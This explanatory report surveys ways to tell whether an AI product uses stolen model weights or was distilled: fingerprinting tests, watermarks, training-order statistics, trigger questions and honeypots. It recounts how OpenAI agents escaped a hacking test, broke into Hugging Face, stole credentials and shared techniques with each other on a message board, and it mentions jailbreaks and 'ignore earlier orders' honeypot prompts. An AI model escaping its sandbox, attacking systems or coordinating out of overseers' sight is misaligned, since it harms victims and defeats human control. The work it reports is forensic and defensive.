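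Rare skills are more useful for telling the two apart. A student learns mainly what its developers thought to ask about, and the three campaigns Anthropic described concentrated on coding, using software tools and reasoning over long tasks. An unaltered copy of Claude would automatically match it in, say, reading medieval shorthand, whereas a student's developers would have had to distil that skill deliberately or build it independently. The experiment with ChatGPT's answers supports this reasoning, although it used small students and far less text than MiniMax allegedly collected.

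Shared mistakes seem promising for the same reason, but an analyst would need ones that other models don't make, such as the same invented middle name for an obscure engineer. Unrelated models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Distillation can pass on a mistake like the invented name if it appears in the answers used for training. It is less likely to pass on a programming error, because engineers who run the programs the teacher wrote will discard those that fail.

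### Traits that point to the weights

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a model reads it. "Unbelievable" might be one token in one model and three in another. A model's weights depend on its tokenizer because they include a separate set of learned numbers for each token. A thief who installs stolen weights will therefore normally keep the original tokenizer, while a distiller can train on plain text with any tokenizer.

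In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) trained a Meta Llama model on answers from an Alibaba Qwen model, and the student kept its own tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. Outsiders can sometimes work out a closed model's tokenizer from the number of tokens it charges for carefully chosen texts. A match with the original model's tokenizer would be strong evidence of theft if the developer had never published it, but weak evidence otherwise, because anyone can adopt a published tokenizer. A thief with enough time could also avoid a match by replacing the tokenizer and retraining the affected weights.

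A near-exact match in next-token probabilities is harder to explain by distillation. Given the same input, an unaltered copy should reproduce the original's probabilities except for small rounding differences. Distillation only brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's on the kind of text used for training. An analyst could therefore identify an unaltered copy quickly if the service reported probabilities, but few thieves would both leave the weights unaltered and keep reporting them.

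Further training blurs the match, so researchers have built tests for altered copies. Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, checked whether such tests also detect distillation. They distilled each of four teachers into each of four smaller students, using each of four training datasets, which produced 64 models that handled both images and text. When each test was set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated models, the best existing test caught 86% of altered copies but none of the distilled models. Distillation had changed the students' fingerprints only slightly, so they still resembled those of the models the students started from.

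A positive result on such a test is therefore evidence against distillation as the whole explanation. The experiment included only 64 distilled models, so the true rate of false alarms on them could still be nearly 5%. At that rate, a positive result would be about 17 times as probable for an altered copy as for a distilled model. If an analyst initially thinks distillation is 100 times as likely as theft, one positive result reduces those odds to about 6 to 1 in favour of distillation. A second, independent sign of the same strength would change them to about 3 to 1 in favour of theft. However, this test needs the suspect's weights, and the models in the experiment had at most 16 billion weights, while K3 has 2.8 trillion.

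Huang and colleagues also built a test that does detect distillation, called DistillTrace, which needs only text from the suspect. The analyst asks the suspect 200 questions and uses the supposed teacher to calculate the probability of each word in the answers. The analyst then repeats this with answers from four unrelated models. If the suspect's answers are consistently more probable under the teacher than the other models' answers, the suspect may have learned from the teacher.

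At a false positive rate of 1%, DistillTrace detected 33% of distilled models. That fell to 10% when the researchers changed how randomly the suspect model chose its words. The original model should assign at least as high a probability to a stolen copy's answers as to a distilled model's, so a positive result can show that a suspect is connected to Claude without showing whether it was distilled or stolen.

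### Hidden traits and common origins

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports a stranger difference between related and unrelated models. The researchers told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists so that only numbers remained, then trained a fresh copy of the same underlying model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl much more often than before. The same kind of transfer occurred with other animals and even with a tendency to give harmful advice.

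The effect generally failed when the teacher and the student came from different underlying models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, probably because both began training from the same initial weights. The researchers also proved a result that helps explain this pattern. If the two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even on unrelated subjects. This isn't guaranteed for a student with different starting weights, because changing the same weights can have a quite different effect.

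This matters to an analyst because distillers normally train their own base model. Training on Claude's answers about spreadsheets might improve K3's handling of spreadsheets, but it should not give K3 Claude's unrelated quirks unless they show in the text of those answers. A product with several quirks that don't show in the text is more likely to share weights with Claude.

The result also suggests a direct test. Anthropic could have a version of Claude with an odd preference write lists of numbers, train the suspect model on them and see whether it acquires the preference. Some companies let customers fine-tune their closed models, so the test might work without access to the suspect's weights. If the suspect acquired the preference, that would show a common origin but not theft, since both models might descend from the same published one.

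### Marks in the answers

A developer can also prepare for distillation by putting a secret pattern into the answers it sells. Xu and colleagues presented one such method, antidistillation fingerprinting, in February 2026.

It builds on an older scheme in which, before the teacher chooses each token, a program combines the last two tokens with a secret key and uses the result to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half. The program then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice because the division changes with almost every token. A student trained on many such answers also becomes slightly more likely to choose green tokens, and anyone with the key can test for this.

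The older scheme favours every green token equally, including words that almost no model would use at that point. Xu and colleagues concentrate on the words a student is likely to learn. They use a small stand-in model to estimate each token's probability, q, and adjust the teacher's preference for the token by q × (G − L), where G is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and L is the total probability of all the green tokens. If "so" and "thus" are both green, and the stand-in gives them probabilities of 60% and 1%, the method favours "so" 60 times as strongly as "thus".

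To check a suspect model, the developer gives it n passages and measures the share g for which its next token is green. An innocent model should choose green about half the time, and the chance that it would reach g or more by luck is at most exp(−2n(g − ½)²). If 52% of the tokens are green, this bound is 45% for 1,000 passages and 0.03% for 10,000. Even a faint preference can therefore be convincing evidence if the developer can test enough passages.

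Xu and colleagues tried this on school mathematics problems, using a teacher with 7 billion weights and students with 3 billion. In the most realistic version, the developer could see only the student's text and had used a different kind of model as the stand-in. They trained 100 students on marked answers and 100 on unmarked ones. Their method caught 55% of the students trained on marked answers without flagging any of the others, and the older scheme caught 24%.

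The test accused none of the 100 innocent students, but the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the results to get that outcome. The true false positive rate at that cut-off could still be as high as 3%. Their formula is more reassuring because it gives an upper limit on the rate of false accusations before anyone runs the test, and in the experiment the actual rate stayed below that limit at every cut-off they tried.

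The mark also makes the teacher worse. The teacher solved 67% of the problems at the strength used in this test, and about 80% with a weaker mark. A developer would probably mark only the answers it sends to suspected distillers, as Xu and colleagues suggest, but the signal weakens when a student also trains on unmarked text. The September advisory similarly recommends that companies quietly alter their answers to suspects. As The Next Web points out, ordinary customers who were wrongly suspected would then get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

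The developer's software adds the mark while the teacher is generating text. The weights themselves don't contain it, so a thief who runs the copy with different software gets unmarked answers. If a developer had marked everything it sold and then found no mark in a very similar product, that would count somewhat in favour of theft. At the detection rate in the experiment, the mark would go undetected in 45% of distilled models and in nearly all stolen copies, so its absence would raise the odds of theft relative to distillation by a factor of only about 2.2.

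### When a thief claims to have distilled

A company caught with a suspiciously similar product can use the excuse that it distilled the original, as many others do. Admitting to distillation would be risky, since American officials now describe it as theft and have threatened sanctions, but it would be much less damaging than admitting to using stolen weights. China's Commerce Ministry openly defends distillation, and Shen reports that several AI experts objected to the accusations against Moonshot, arguing that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output.

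Dates could disprove the excuse of distillation, since nobody can distil a model without getting answers from it. The strongest evidence against it would be a product that shares the peculiarities of an unreleased model, though that would not rule out distillation through unauthorised access of the kind the Discord group reportedly had to Mythos.

Investigators could also look for knowledge that the company had no plausible way of collecting. A student learns that a little-known engineer worked on a certain bridge only if someone asked the teacher about that engineer or the student's other training text included the fact. Broad agreement with the original on thousands of such facts, including the ones it gets wrong, would be hard to produce with 16 million exchanges mostly about coding. Abilities that the original's developer refuses to sell, such as writing cyberattacks, would also be hard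 to acquire this way, although the jailbreaks described in the September advisory show that distillers try to get forbidden answers.

A company that only distilled should also have records of the questions it sent and the answers it received, as well as versions of its model from before and during the training. It might refuse to show them for commercial reasons, or because they would prove that it had broken the teacher's terms of use. A thief could also offer some genuine records if it had bought a few million answers as cover, so proving that a company distilled Claude does not rule out that it also stole the weights.

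The hardest case is a thief who never releases the stolen model and uses it only as a teacher. The thief could query this private copy without limit, see the probability of every token, remove the refusals and get answers without a watermark. They could then train a new model on the results, with its own tokenizer and starting weights. That model would be distilled, so tests for altered copies would correctly find no stolen weights in it. The original's developer might notice that the new model had learned more from the original than the known accounts could have supplied, but resellers and cloud services hide so much traffic that the developer would struggle to prove this.

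## Can questioning a product show which model is inside?

If a thief builds a public product on a stolen model, the model's developer can put questions to the product and compare its answers with the original model's. But the thief will probably have trained the copy further and given it hidden instructions, so the answers won't match exactly. Unrelated models also often give similar answers, because their developers train them on much of the same web text. The developer therefore needs questions that a modified copy would answer like the original but unrelated models would not.

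### Reading the weights works much better

To compare tests of this kind, researchers need models whose ancestry they already know. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built LeaFBench from seven open-weight models, with between 1.1 billion and 14 billion weights, and their descendants. Its 65 different sets of weights include versions trained further on medicine or programming, compressed versions and blends of two models. LeaFBench also runs the seven chat models under different conditions, for example with hidden instructions to play a character or with documents to consult. This adds 84 targets with unchanged weights, for a total of 149.

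A test must compare each target with 13 possible sources, which makes 1,937 pairs. In about 1,660 of them, the two models belong to different families, so a match would be a false alarm. A 1% false positive rate would produce about 17 false alarms.

At that rate, a test that compares how widely the weights vary in each layer caught 99% of derived models, and another that compares combinations of weights caught 94%. A third test, REEF, also needs the weights, but uses them to run the model. It feeds the same text to both models and compares the numbers they compute internally, and it caught 63%. None of the four tests that only question the suspect model caught more than 36%.

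Even the tests that read weights may work less well on a modern product. Huang and colleagues found that tests built for text models were much worse at identifying models that also handle images, as many commercial models do. A thief who sells access to a stolen model also doesn't hand over the weights, so the developer has to work from the model's answers.

### Asking the same question with and without typos

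In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked at how a model's answers change when the question contains a typo. Two unrelated models may write similar code for a simple exercise, but a typo may lead one to guess at a different task and the other to add a long explanation. A model derived from the first should tend to react as the first does.

The analyst takes the first 20 words of four programming exercises and makes four misspelled versions of each, swapping neighbouring letters in five of the words. With the originals, that makes 20 prompts. Because a model's answers vary, the analyst gives each prompt to both the source and the suspect ten times, collecting 200 answers from each.

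A separate program turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The analyst averages the ten lists for each prompt, then subtracts the average for the correctly spelled exercise from the average for each misspelled version. Each result describes how one set of typos changed the answers. There are 16 results for each model, and the analyst scales them all to the same magnitude so that one large change doesn't dominate.

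Some of every change may have little to do with the particular typo. Any misspelling might make a model write more cautiously, for example. The analyst removes this common part by subtracting the model's average change from each of its 16 changes, and then compares what remains:

τ = (1/K) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄) · (tᵢ − t̄)

Here K is 16, sᵢ and tᵢ are the source's and the suspect's changes for misspelled prompt i, and s̄ and t̄ are each model's average change. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. If the score τ is above a chosen threshold, the analyst treats the suspect as a derived model.

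Suppose there were only two misspelled prompts and each list had two numbers. If the source's changes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). A suspect with the same changes in the same order scores 0.5, and one with them in the opposite order scores −0.5. A suspect whose change is (1, 0) for both prompts scores zero, because subtracting its average leaves only zeros.

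Han and colleagues checked that the pairing mattered by shuffling the suspect's changes, so that they compared the source's reaction to one prompt with the suspect's reaction to another. This reduced the share of derived models caught from 40% to 5%, at a false positive rate of 1%.

That 40% is the best result on LeaFBench among the answer-only tests they compared, including two that first need training on examples. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an earlier test, ZeroPrint, which also alters questions slightly and measures how the answers change. It caught 37% in their own experiment and 32% when Han and colleagues ran it again.

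Researchers also report how often a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. This figure is 78% for SetPrint and would be 50% for a useless test. ZeroPrint's rose from 72% to 78% when it used 600 answers instead of 200, so SetPrint might also improve with more questions, which a developer investigating a theft could easily afford.

### What a match is worth

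At these rates, a positive result is about 40 times as likely for a derived model as for an unrelated one. If the analyst began with odds of 1 to 100 that the product contained a derived model, a positive result would raise them to 40 to 100, a probability of 29%. A negative result would lower the original odds only to about 1 to 166, because SetPrint misses 60% of derived models.

These calculations assume that the alternative is an unrelated model, but the more likely alternative is often a distilled one. LeaFBench includes seven distilled models, but Shao and colleagues classified each by the weights it started from. One model learned from DeepSeek's R1 but started as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, so it counts as a Qwen model, and R1 isn't among the 13 sources. Judging by the list of models, none of the innocent pairs consists of a distilled model and the model it learned from.

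The 1% false positive rate therefore doesn't measure how often SetPrint would flag an honestly labelled student of Claude. That rate is probably higher, since SetPrint uses only a model's answers.

The 40% may also be too optimistic for a thief's product. More than half of LeaFBench's targets have unaltered weights, and Han and colleagues report only an overall figure. Shao and colleagues broke down the results of older tests, including one called MET. It scored a chat model above an unrelated model 72% of the time when the chat model merely had instructions to play a character, but only 50.5% of the time, close to chance, when somebody had trained it further.

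A thief who stole a raw model and taught it to chat would be harder to catch by questioning than one who stole the finished version. Developers first train a raw model to continue text, then teach it to follow instructions. MET ranked a derived model above an unrelated one 81% of the time when the source was the finished version of Qwen2.5-14B, but only 44% of the time when the source was the raw version. Shao and colleagues think this is probably because raw models give more random and varied answers.

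A product may also combine several models. If the stolen one answers only the hard questions and an open-weight model answers the rest, most of the 200 answers could come from the wrong model.

Finally, Han and colleagues measured detection using a threshold fitted to models whose ancestry they already knew. An analyst has to choose the threshold before testing a real product, preferably by trying the test on many models known not to contain the stolen weights, including some trained on the original's outputs.

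### Unrelated models can look like relatives

Similar behaviour has a more basic weakness as evidence of copying. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* using Pythia, a family of open models built for studying training. They measured how often other models chose the same next token as Pythia-1.4B on a set of text passages.

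| Model compared with Pythia-1.4B | Relationship | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A version trained further for chat | derived | 0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B-deduped | independent | 0.80 |
| A version trained further on a company's documentation | derived | 0.77 |
| Microsoft's Phi-2 | independent | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | independent | 0.49 |

Pythia-1.4B-deduped was trained separately from Pythia-1.4B, on the same text with duplicates removed. It resembled Pythia-1.4B more closely than one of that model's true derivatives did. An existing test based on this measure would have put the chance of independent models being this similar at about 1 in 100,000, wrongly indicating that one came from the other.

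Kuditipudi and colleagues point out a similar result for versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral's 7-billion-weight model. They consider the two versions independent, yet on another team's test the two matched more closely than version 0.1 matched any of its own derivatives.

A rival could build a similar model without stealing weights by hiring engineers from the original developer and following a similar training recipe with similar data. LeaFBench contains few pairs of independently trained models that are this alike, so its false positive rates may understate how often a test would wrongly flag the rivals a developer is most likely to suspect.

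### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues proposed a test that avoids this problem by using the order of the training text. Developers normally shuffle the text before training, and a model retains passages it saw late in training slightly better than those it saw early. A derived model keeps some of this pattern, but an independent model doesn't have it, even if its developer used exactly the same text, because the order was different.

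The developer takes a random sample of passages from its own training data and notes when each one appeared in its model's training. It then finds the probability that the suspect model assigns to each passage. If the suspect is a copy, it should tend to assign higher probabilities to the passages that appeared later.

The test measures this tendency with Spearman's rank correlation. The developer ranks the passages once by their position in training and once by their probability. With n passages and no ties, the correlation is

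ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between passage i's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and zero means that they have no overall tendency to agree. Suppose that five passages came in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and that their probability ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four of the ranks differ by one, so Σdᵢ² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

Real correlations are far smaller, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. For an independent model, chance produces correlations of about 1/√n in either direction, where n is the number of passages. With 100,000 passages, that is about 0.003. A correlation of 0.02 would be more than six times that, and chance would produce one that large less than once in a billion tests.

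Some passages are easy for any model to predict, which hides the effect. The developer can correct for this by subtracting the logarithm of the probability that an unrelated reference model gives to each passage. How well this works depends heavily on the reference. In one comparison with 20 million tokens, the chance of getting the observed correlation by luck was 21% without a reference and 0.8% with Meta's Llama 3. With a Pythia model of the same size, trained on nearly the same text in another order, the chance was below 1 in 10^19. A much smaller Pythia model also worked well enough, so a large AI company could probably use one of its own smaller models.

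### Why false alarms are under control

The p-value is the chance of getting a correlation at least as high as the observed one by luck. For most tests of ancestry, researchers have to estimate the rate of false alarms by trying known innocent models, and the next innocent model may differ from those. Here the developer can calculate the rate because it knows the order was random.

The developer could shuffle the passages' positions 999 times and recalculate the correlation after each shuffle. If the suspect is independent, the real order is just one more random order, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the highest of the 1,000 correlations. This is true whatever text the suspect's maker used and however similar the two models' answers are. In practice, a formula gives the same kind of result without shuffling, and lets the developer calculate p-values much smaller than 1 in 1,000.

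Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 models that others had made by further training Pythia or OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The original models had between 1 billion and 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million. When they tested six models against training-data orders that none of them had learned from, every p-value was above 10%, as it should usually be when there is no link.

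The three weakest results came from small Pythia models that further training had damaged. The originals gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 5%, and the damaged models gave it between 0.4% and 1.1%. A thief could perhaps escape the test this way, but would end up with a much worse model.

Ordinary further training didn't erase the signal so easily. The researchers took a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights halfway through its training and tested whether the order of its training data up to that point was still detectable in the finished model. The p-value was about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶.

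The test also found an apparent labeling mistake that nobody had been looking for. The model published as Pythia-2.8B-deduped showed no trace of the order of the deduplicated text, but matched the order of the original text with a p-value of about 10^-60.

### Could a robbed developer use it?

A developer whose weights were stolen would still have the original training data and, if it kept good records, the order in which the data was used. It wouldn't need to have prepared for the theft in any other way. The thief couldn't work out from the weights alone which passages the developer would choose for testing the product.

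But the developer would need probabilities from the product, and many commercial services return only text. The developer could estimate them by giving the product the beginning of each passage and checking whether the next token it produces matches the passage. Kuditipudi and colleagues simulated this with an OLMo model and 3 million passages. One attempt per passage gave a p-value of about 1 in 6,000, and four attempts gave about 1 in 2 million.

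The number of requests is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the cost. A test on 64 million tokens would have cost an estimated $179 at the May 2025 price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, but that estimate involves 56 million separate requests. At ten requests a second, they would take about nine weeks, and the product's owner might well notice. The 3 million requests in the text-only simulation would take about three and a half days at the same speed.

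It is less clear whether the test would work on a frontier model, since the largest model tested had 12 billion weights. Within the Pythia family, larger models kept a stronger trace of the order. But OLMo was trained on more text than Pythia, and testing it took 10 to 50 times as many passages. A frontier developer can find out only by trying the test on its own models and altered versions of them.

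The guarantee against false alarms also has a gap, because it covers only models that are independent of the original, and a distilled student isn't. The original's answers might carry a faint trace of its training order into the student. A student would probably show much less of this trace than a copy would, but the experiments used models made by further training, not distilled students. A developer could settle this by distilling its own model several times and running the test on the students.

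Convincing others is difficult because they would need the training data and its order to check the result, and AI companies treat these as secrets. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### Secret trigger questions

A developer can also ask questions that only its own model and that model's descendants are likely to answer in a particular strange way. It can plant such an answer by training the model on a secret passphrase, as Banerjee suggested, or search for strange answers the model already gives.

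A planted response can be very distinctive. Suppose the developer trains the model to answer the passphrase with a random string of 30 ones and zeros. An unrelated model that produced a random string of that length would have less than a one in a billion chance of matching it. A distiller would also be unlikely to copy the response, since it wouldn't know the passphrase.

However, the developer has to plant the response before the theft, and in every version that somebody might steal. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues give this as a reason to search instead for responses the model already gives. They exploit models' tendency to obey instructions hidden in their input.

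*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions, whose answers are easy to score. Suppose the original model correctly answers B to a chemistry question and gives D a very low probability. The developer puts a string of tokens in front of the question and uses the original's weights to keep revising the string until the original answers D. The string often looks like gibberish, and it usually doesn't change an unrelated model's answer.

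The method keeps a question only if the change is large enough. If the model gives D a probability q, the log-odds of D are L = ln(q / (1 − q)), which is zero when q is one half. The margin is

Γ = min(L with the string, −L without it)

A margin of 3 means that D had a probability of at most about 5% before the developer added the string and at least 95% afterwards. The developer collects 20 such questions, asks the suspect each one and counts how often it gives the strange answer.

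Wu and colleagues tested this on four original models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights. For the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B, derived models gave the strange answer to 68% of the questions on average, and unrelated models to 10%. The difference was smaller for Llama 3, at 45% for derived models and 29% for unrelated ones. Across the four originals, a derived model outscored an unrelated one 98.6% of the time on average.

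That is much higher than SetPrint's 78%, but the two results come from different sets of models. Wu and colleagues' set is probably easier, since ZeroPrint scored 91% on it and only 72% on LeaFBench. It also has only 8 to 11 unrelated models for each original. A threshold that flags none of nine unrelated models could still have a false positive rate as high as 28%.

In a trial through OpenRouter, a commercial service that gives customers access to many models, the original Llama 3 gave the strange answer to only 29% of its own trigger questions. Three unrelated models gave it to between 0% and 12%. Llama 3 still scored highest, but a developer would want more than 20 questions before accusing anyone.

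These questions don't separate theft from distillation either. Wu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on a Mistral model's answers to 2,472 ordinary multiple-choice questions that contained no trigger strings. Before training, the Llama model outscored about 31% of the unrelated models on Mistral's trigger questions. Afterwards, it outscored about 88%. It had apparently learned some of the Mistral model's odd responses along with its ordinary answers.

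The search has the advantage that a developer can begin it after seeing a suspicious product. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, it took about 20 minutes per question, or nearly seven hours for a set of 20. A frontier model would require far more computing power. The developer must keep the questions secret until it uses them. A hostile host can weaken many marks, whether the developer planted or found them, so a product that fails to give the expected answers may still contain the stolen model.

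### Two public disputes

Public disputes over copied models have mostly involved open-weight models, which anyone can examine. In late May 2024, Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that handles images and text. A GitHub user noticed that its code and settings closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest.

MiniCPM's developers then found a stronger clue. They had trained their model to read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips, using scans they hadn't published. Llama3-V could read the characters too, and made some of the same mistakes. Two of the students apologised, and the group withdrew Llama3-V within about a week of its release.

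The bamboo strips worked much like an unplanned secret trigger question. The students could hardly have taught Llama3-V to read the characters without the scans. Distillation was also an unlikely explanation, as it is for any rare skill that outsiders don't know about. The developer of a closed model might have similar evidence if it had trained the model on unusual private material and never advertised the result.

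The second dispute lasted longer and had no agreed outcome. Huawei published the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model on 30 June 2025. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed the model came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, because the spread of the weights changed from layer to layer in nearly the same way in both. Huawei denied this and said it had developed and trained the model itself. In August, Shao and colleagues wrote only that several studies suggested a well-known model "may have been developed based on Qwen-2.5".

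HonestAGI's measure caught 99% of derived models on LeaFBench, so the accusation deserved a serious answer. But LeaFBench's original models use all their weights for every token, while Pangu Pro divides many of its weights among experts, and nobody had established how often the measure falsely flags such models. Huawei's training records could have settled whether Pangu Pro was derived from another model, but outsiders had only the finished weights.

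## Can the target of an AI-run cyberattack tell which model ran it?

If a thief uses a stolen model only for hacking, outsiders have no product they can query. The targets are the most likely to notice the model, but they see only what the attacker does on their machines. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, was in almost this position in July 2026. AI agents (models connected to software that lets them run commands and react to the results) broke into its internal systems over several days.

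The agents ran on OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a hacking test, and nobody had stolen any weights. But Hugging Face did not know that at first. It faced a highly capable attack by an unidentified model and had no provider logs to consult, so the case is a fair test of what the target of an attack by a stolen model could work out.

### What the target knew on 16 July

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's security software, which uses a language model to sort real alarms from noise, had flagged the break-in. Staff then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, finishing in hours what would usually take days. They concluded that an autonomous system had run the attack from start to finish, using many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The software around the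 model looked as if it had been built for security research.

Hugging Face could not identify the model. It suggested "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one", but both guesses were wrong, and the main model responsible turned out to be an unreleased one that its developer was testing. The guesses were sensible, since an ordinary attacker could get either kind of model more easily than a closed model's weights, but they also left out the possibility of a stolen model.

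Hugging Face had unusually good evidence, because few victims get hold of an intruder's records. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary of a timeline that the company published on 27 July. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face rebuilt them partly from the agents' own logs, which it recovered from an outside machine that the agents had taken over as a base. It matched those logs with its own and deciphered most of the encrypted material. It apparently had most of these records when it wrote that the model was unknown, since it was already counting more than 17,000 events.

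### How the models got their names

The answer came from OpenAI, partly by luck. According to its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts this on 16 July. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, but the staff saw no connection with Hugging Face.

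The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left in an outside storage account, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. During its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that the model had been unknown until then.

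A set of credentials, an account and a server name connected the two companies. Nobody had recognised a model by its behaviour. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI without the call, but that would have identified the company and not the models. Only OpenAI could say that two models were involved. GPT-5.6 Sol was running without its usual safeguards, and an internal research prototype did most of the work. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype, so no outsider had a copy for comparison.

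Suppose a foreign intelligence service had run a stolen copy of that prototype on servers OpenAI had never seen. OpenAI would have had no alarm on 19 July, no stash of credentials to clear up and no reason to call Hugging Face. Hugging Face could have had the same record of 17,600 actions and still not known which model took them.

Even OpenAI, with full access to its own machines, took a week after the last recovered action to link the attack to its model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In late June, for example, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of hacking test and decided they didn't need to stop it.

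### Signs that an AI was at work

The 17,600 actions took just under 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds, day and night. That pace doesn't prove much, because a team of ten people on each shift could keep it up if each entered a command every three or four minutes, and a simple scanning script goes far faster.

The way the attacker handled failure is more telling. Most of its actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). A script continues down its list after a failure, while a person reads the error and tries something else but can follow only a few leads at once. Hugging Face thought that agents differed from earlier attackers in how many paths they could test and how quickly they replaced the ones that failed. The agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level control in several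 groups of servers in under 13 hours. Greenblatt (2026) counted about 700 agents in the attack, based on an investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research.

Defenders can also test for an AI directly with a honeypot, a decoy computer set up to attract attackers so that its owner can watch them. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), by Reworr and Volkov, describes one that plants instructions for the attacker, such as a request to ignore earlier orders and answer a simple question. An ordinary bot won't answer sensibly, and a person needs time to read the question, so a very fast, sensible answer suggests a language model. This test has become less reliable because developers now train models to ignore planted instructions.

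These signs are much the same for any capable model. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. This was the most distinctive habit in the company's records, and it might help analysts recognise the model if they knew which models do it and how often. But careful human engineers use the setting too.

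Agents also learn from each other, which makes it harder to tell which model ran an attack. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board during the test, and OpenAI found that they shared stolen credentials, tools and techniques there. One agent running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced a break-in method that the prototype had already used. An analyst who took that method as evidence of the prototype would have attributed the second break-in to the wrong model.

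People may also suspect an attack when there has been none, and then asking which model ran it starts from a false premise. In one week of November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported that the outages drew attention to AI, but the government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. AI may have contributed indirectly, because organisations were rushing to patch flaws that it had found. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on that work.

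### Recognising the software around the model

A harness is the program that connects a model to its tools. It passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and controls how long to wait for them. Harnesses have their own patterns of behavior, which a target can often observe more easily than the model's.

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a website to record how six web-browsing agents behaved. They logged the timing of each agent's requests, how it opened encrypted connections, the technical details it sent about its browser, and its mouse and keyboard activity. A simple classifier identified all six agents without error, and also separated them from human visitors and older web crawlers.

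Three of the six agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the classifier must have told them apart by their software. The other three were products from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each company had supplied both the model and the software, so the experiment can't show whether the classifier recognized the model or the software.

The harness therefore doesn't reliably identify the model. Researchers have run GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, inside Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming. If that setup had been used in an attack, a target that recognised Claude Code and blamed Claude would have been wrong. A thief can just as easily run stolen weights in a free harness that thousands of other people use. In July, Hugging Face had a plausible idea of the type of harness but no idea which model was running in it.

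### A trap that makes the attacker write

Ordinary intrusion logs contain few long passages of the attacking model's own writing. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) therefore built decoy services that make an attacking agent write. In one, the agent finds what looks like a store of passwords for electricity substations. Before releasing them, the service prompts the agent to name its model and requires written text at each step. These demands look like ordinary office procedure, so an agent trying to get the passwords has a reason to comply.

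A request is useful for identification only if different models respond to it differently. Pasquini and colleagues measure this with δ, the average total variation distance between two attackers' responses, taken over all pairs of attackers with different models or harnesses. For two models, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities of giving each response. It ranges from 0, when a response gives no help in telling the models apart, to 1, when a single response always identifies the right one. Suppose that one model gives "maintenance" as its reason 70% of the time and "deployment" 30%, while another gives them 20% and 80% of the time. The distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5. An analyst who knew that one of these two models was responsible, with even odds, could name the right one 75% of the time from a single response.

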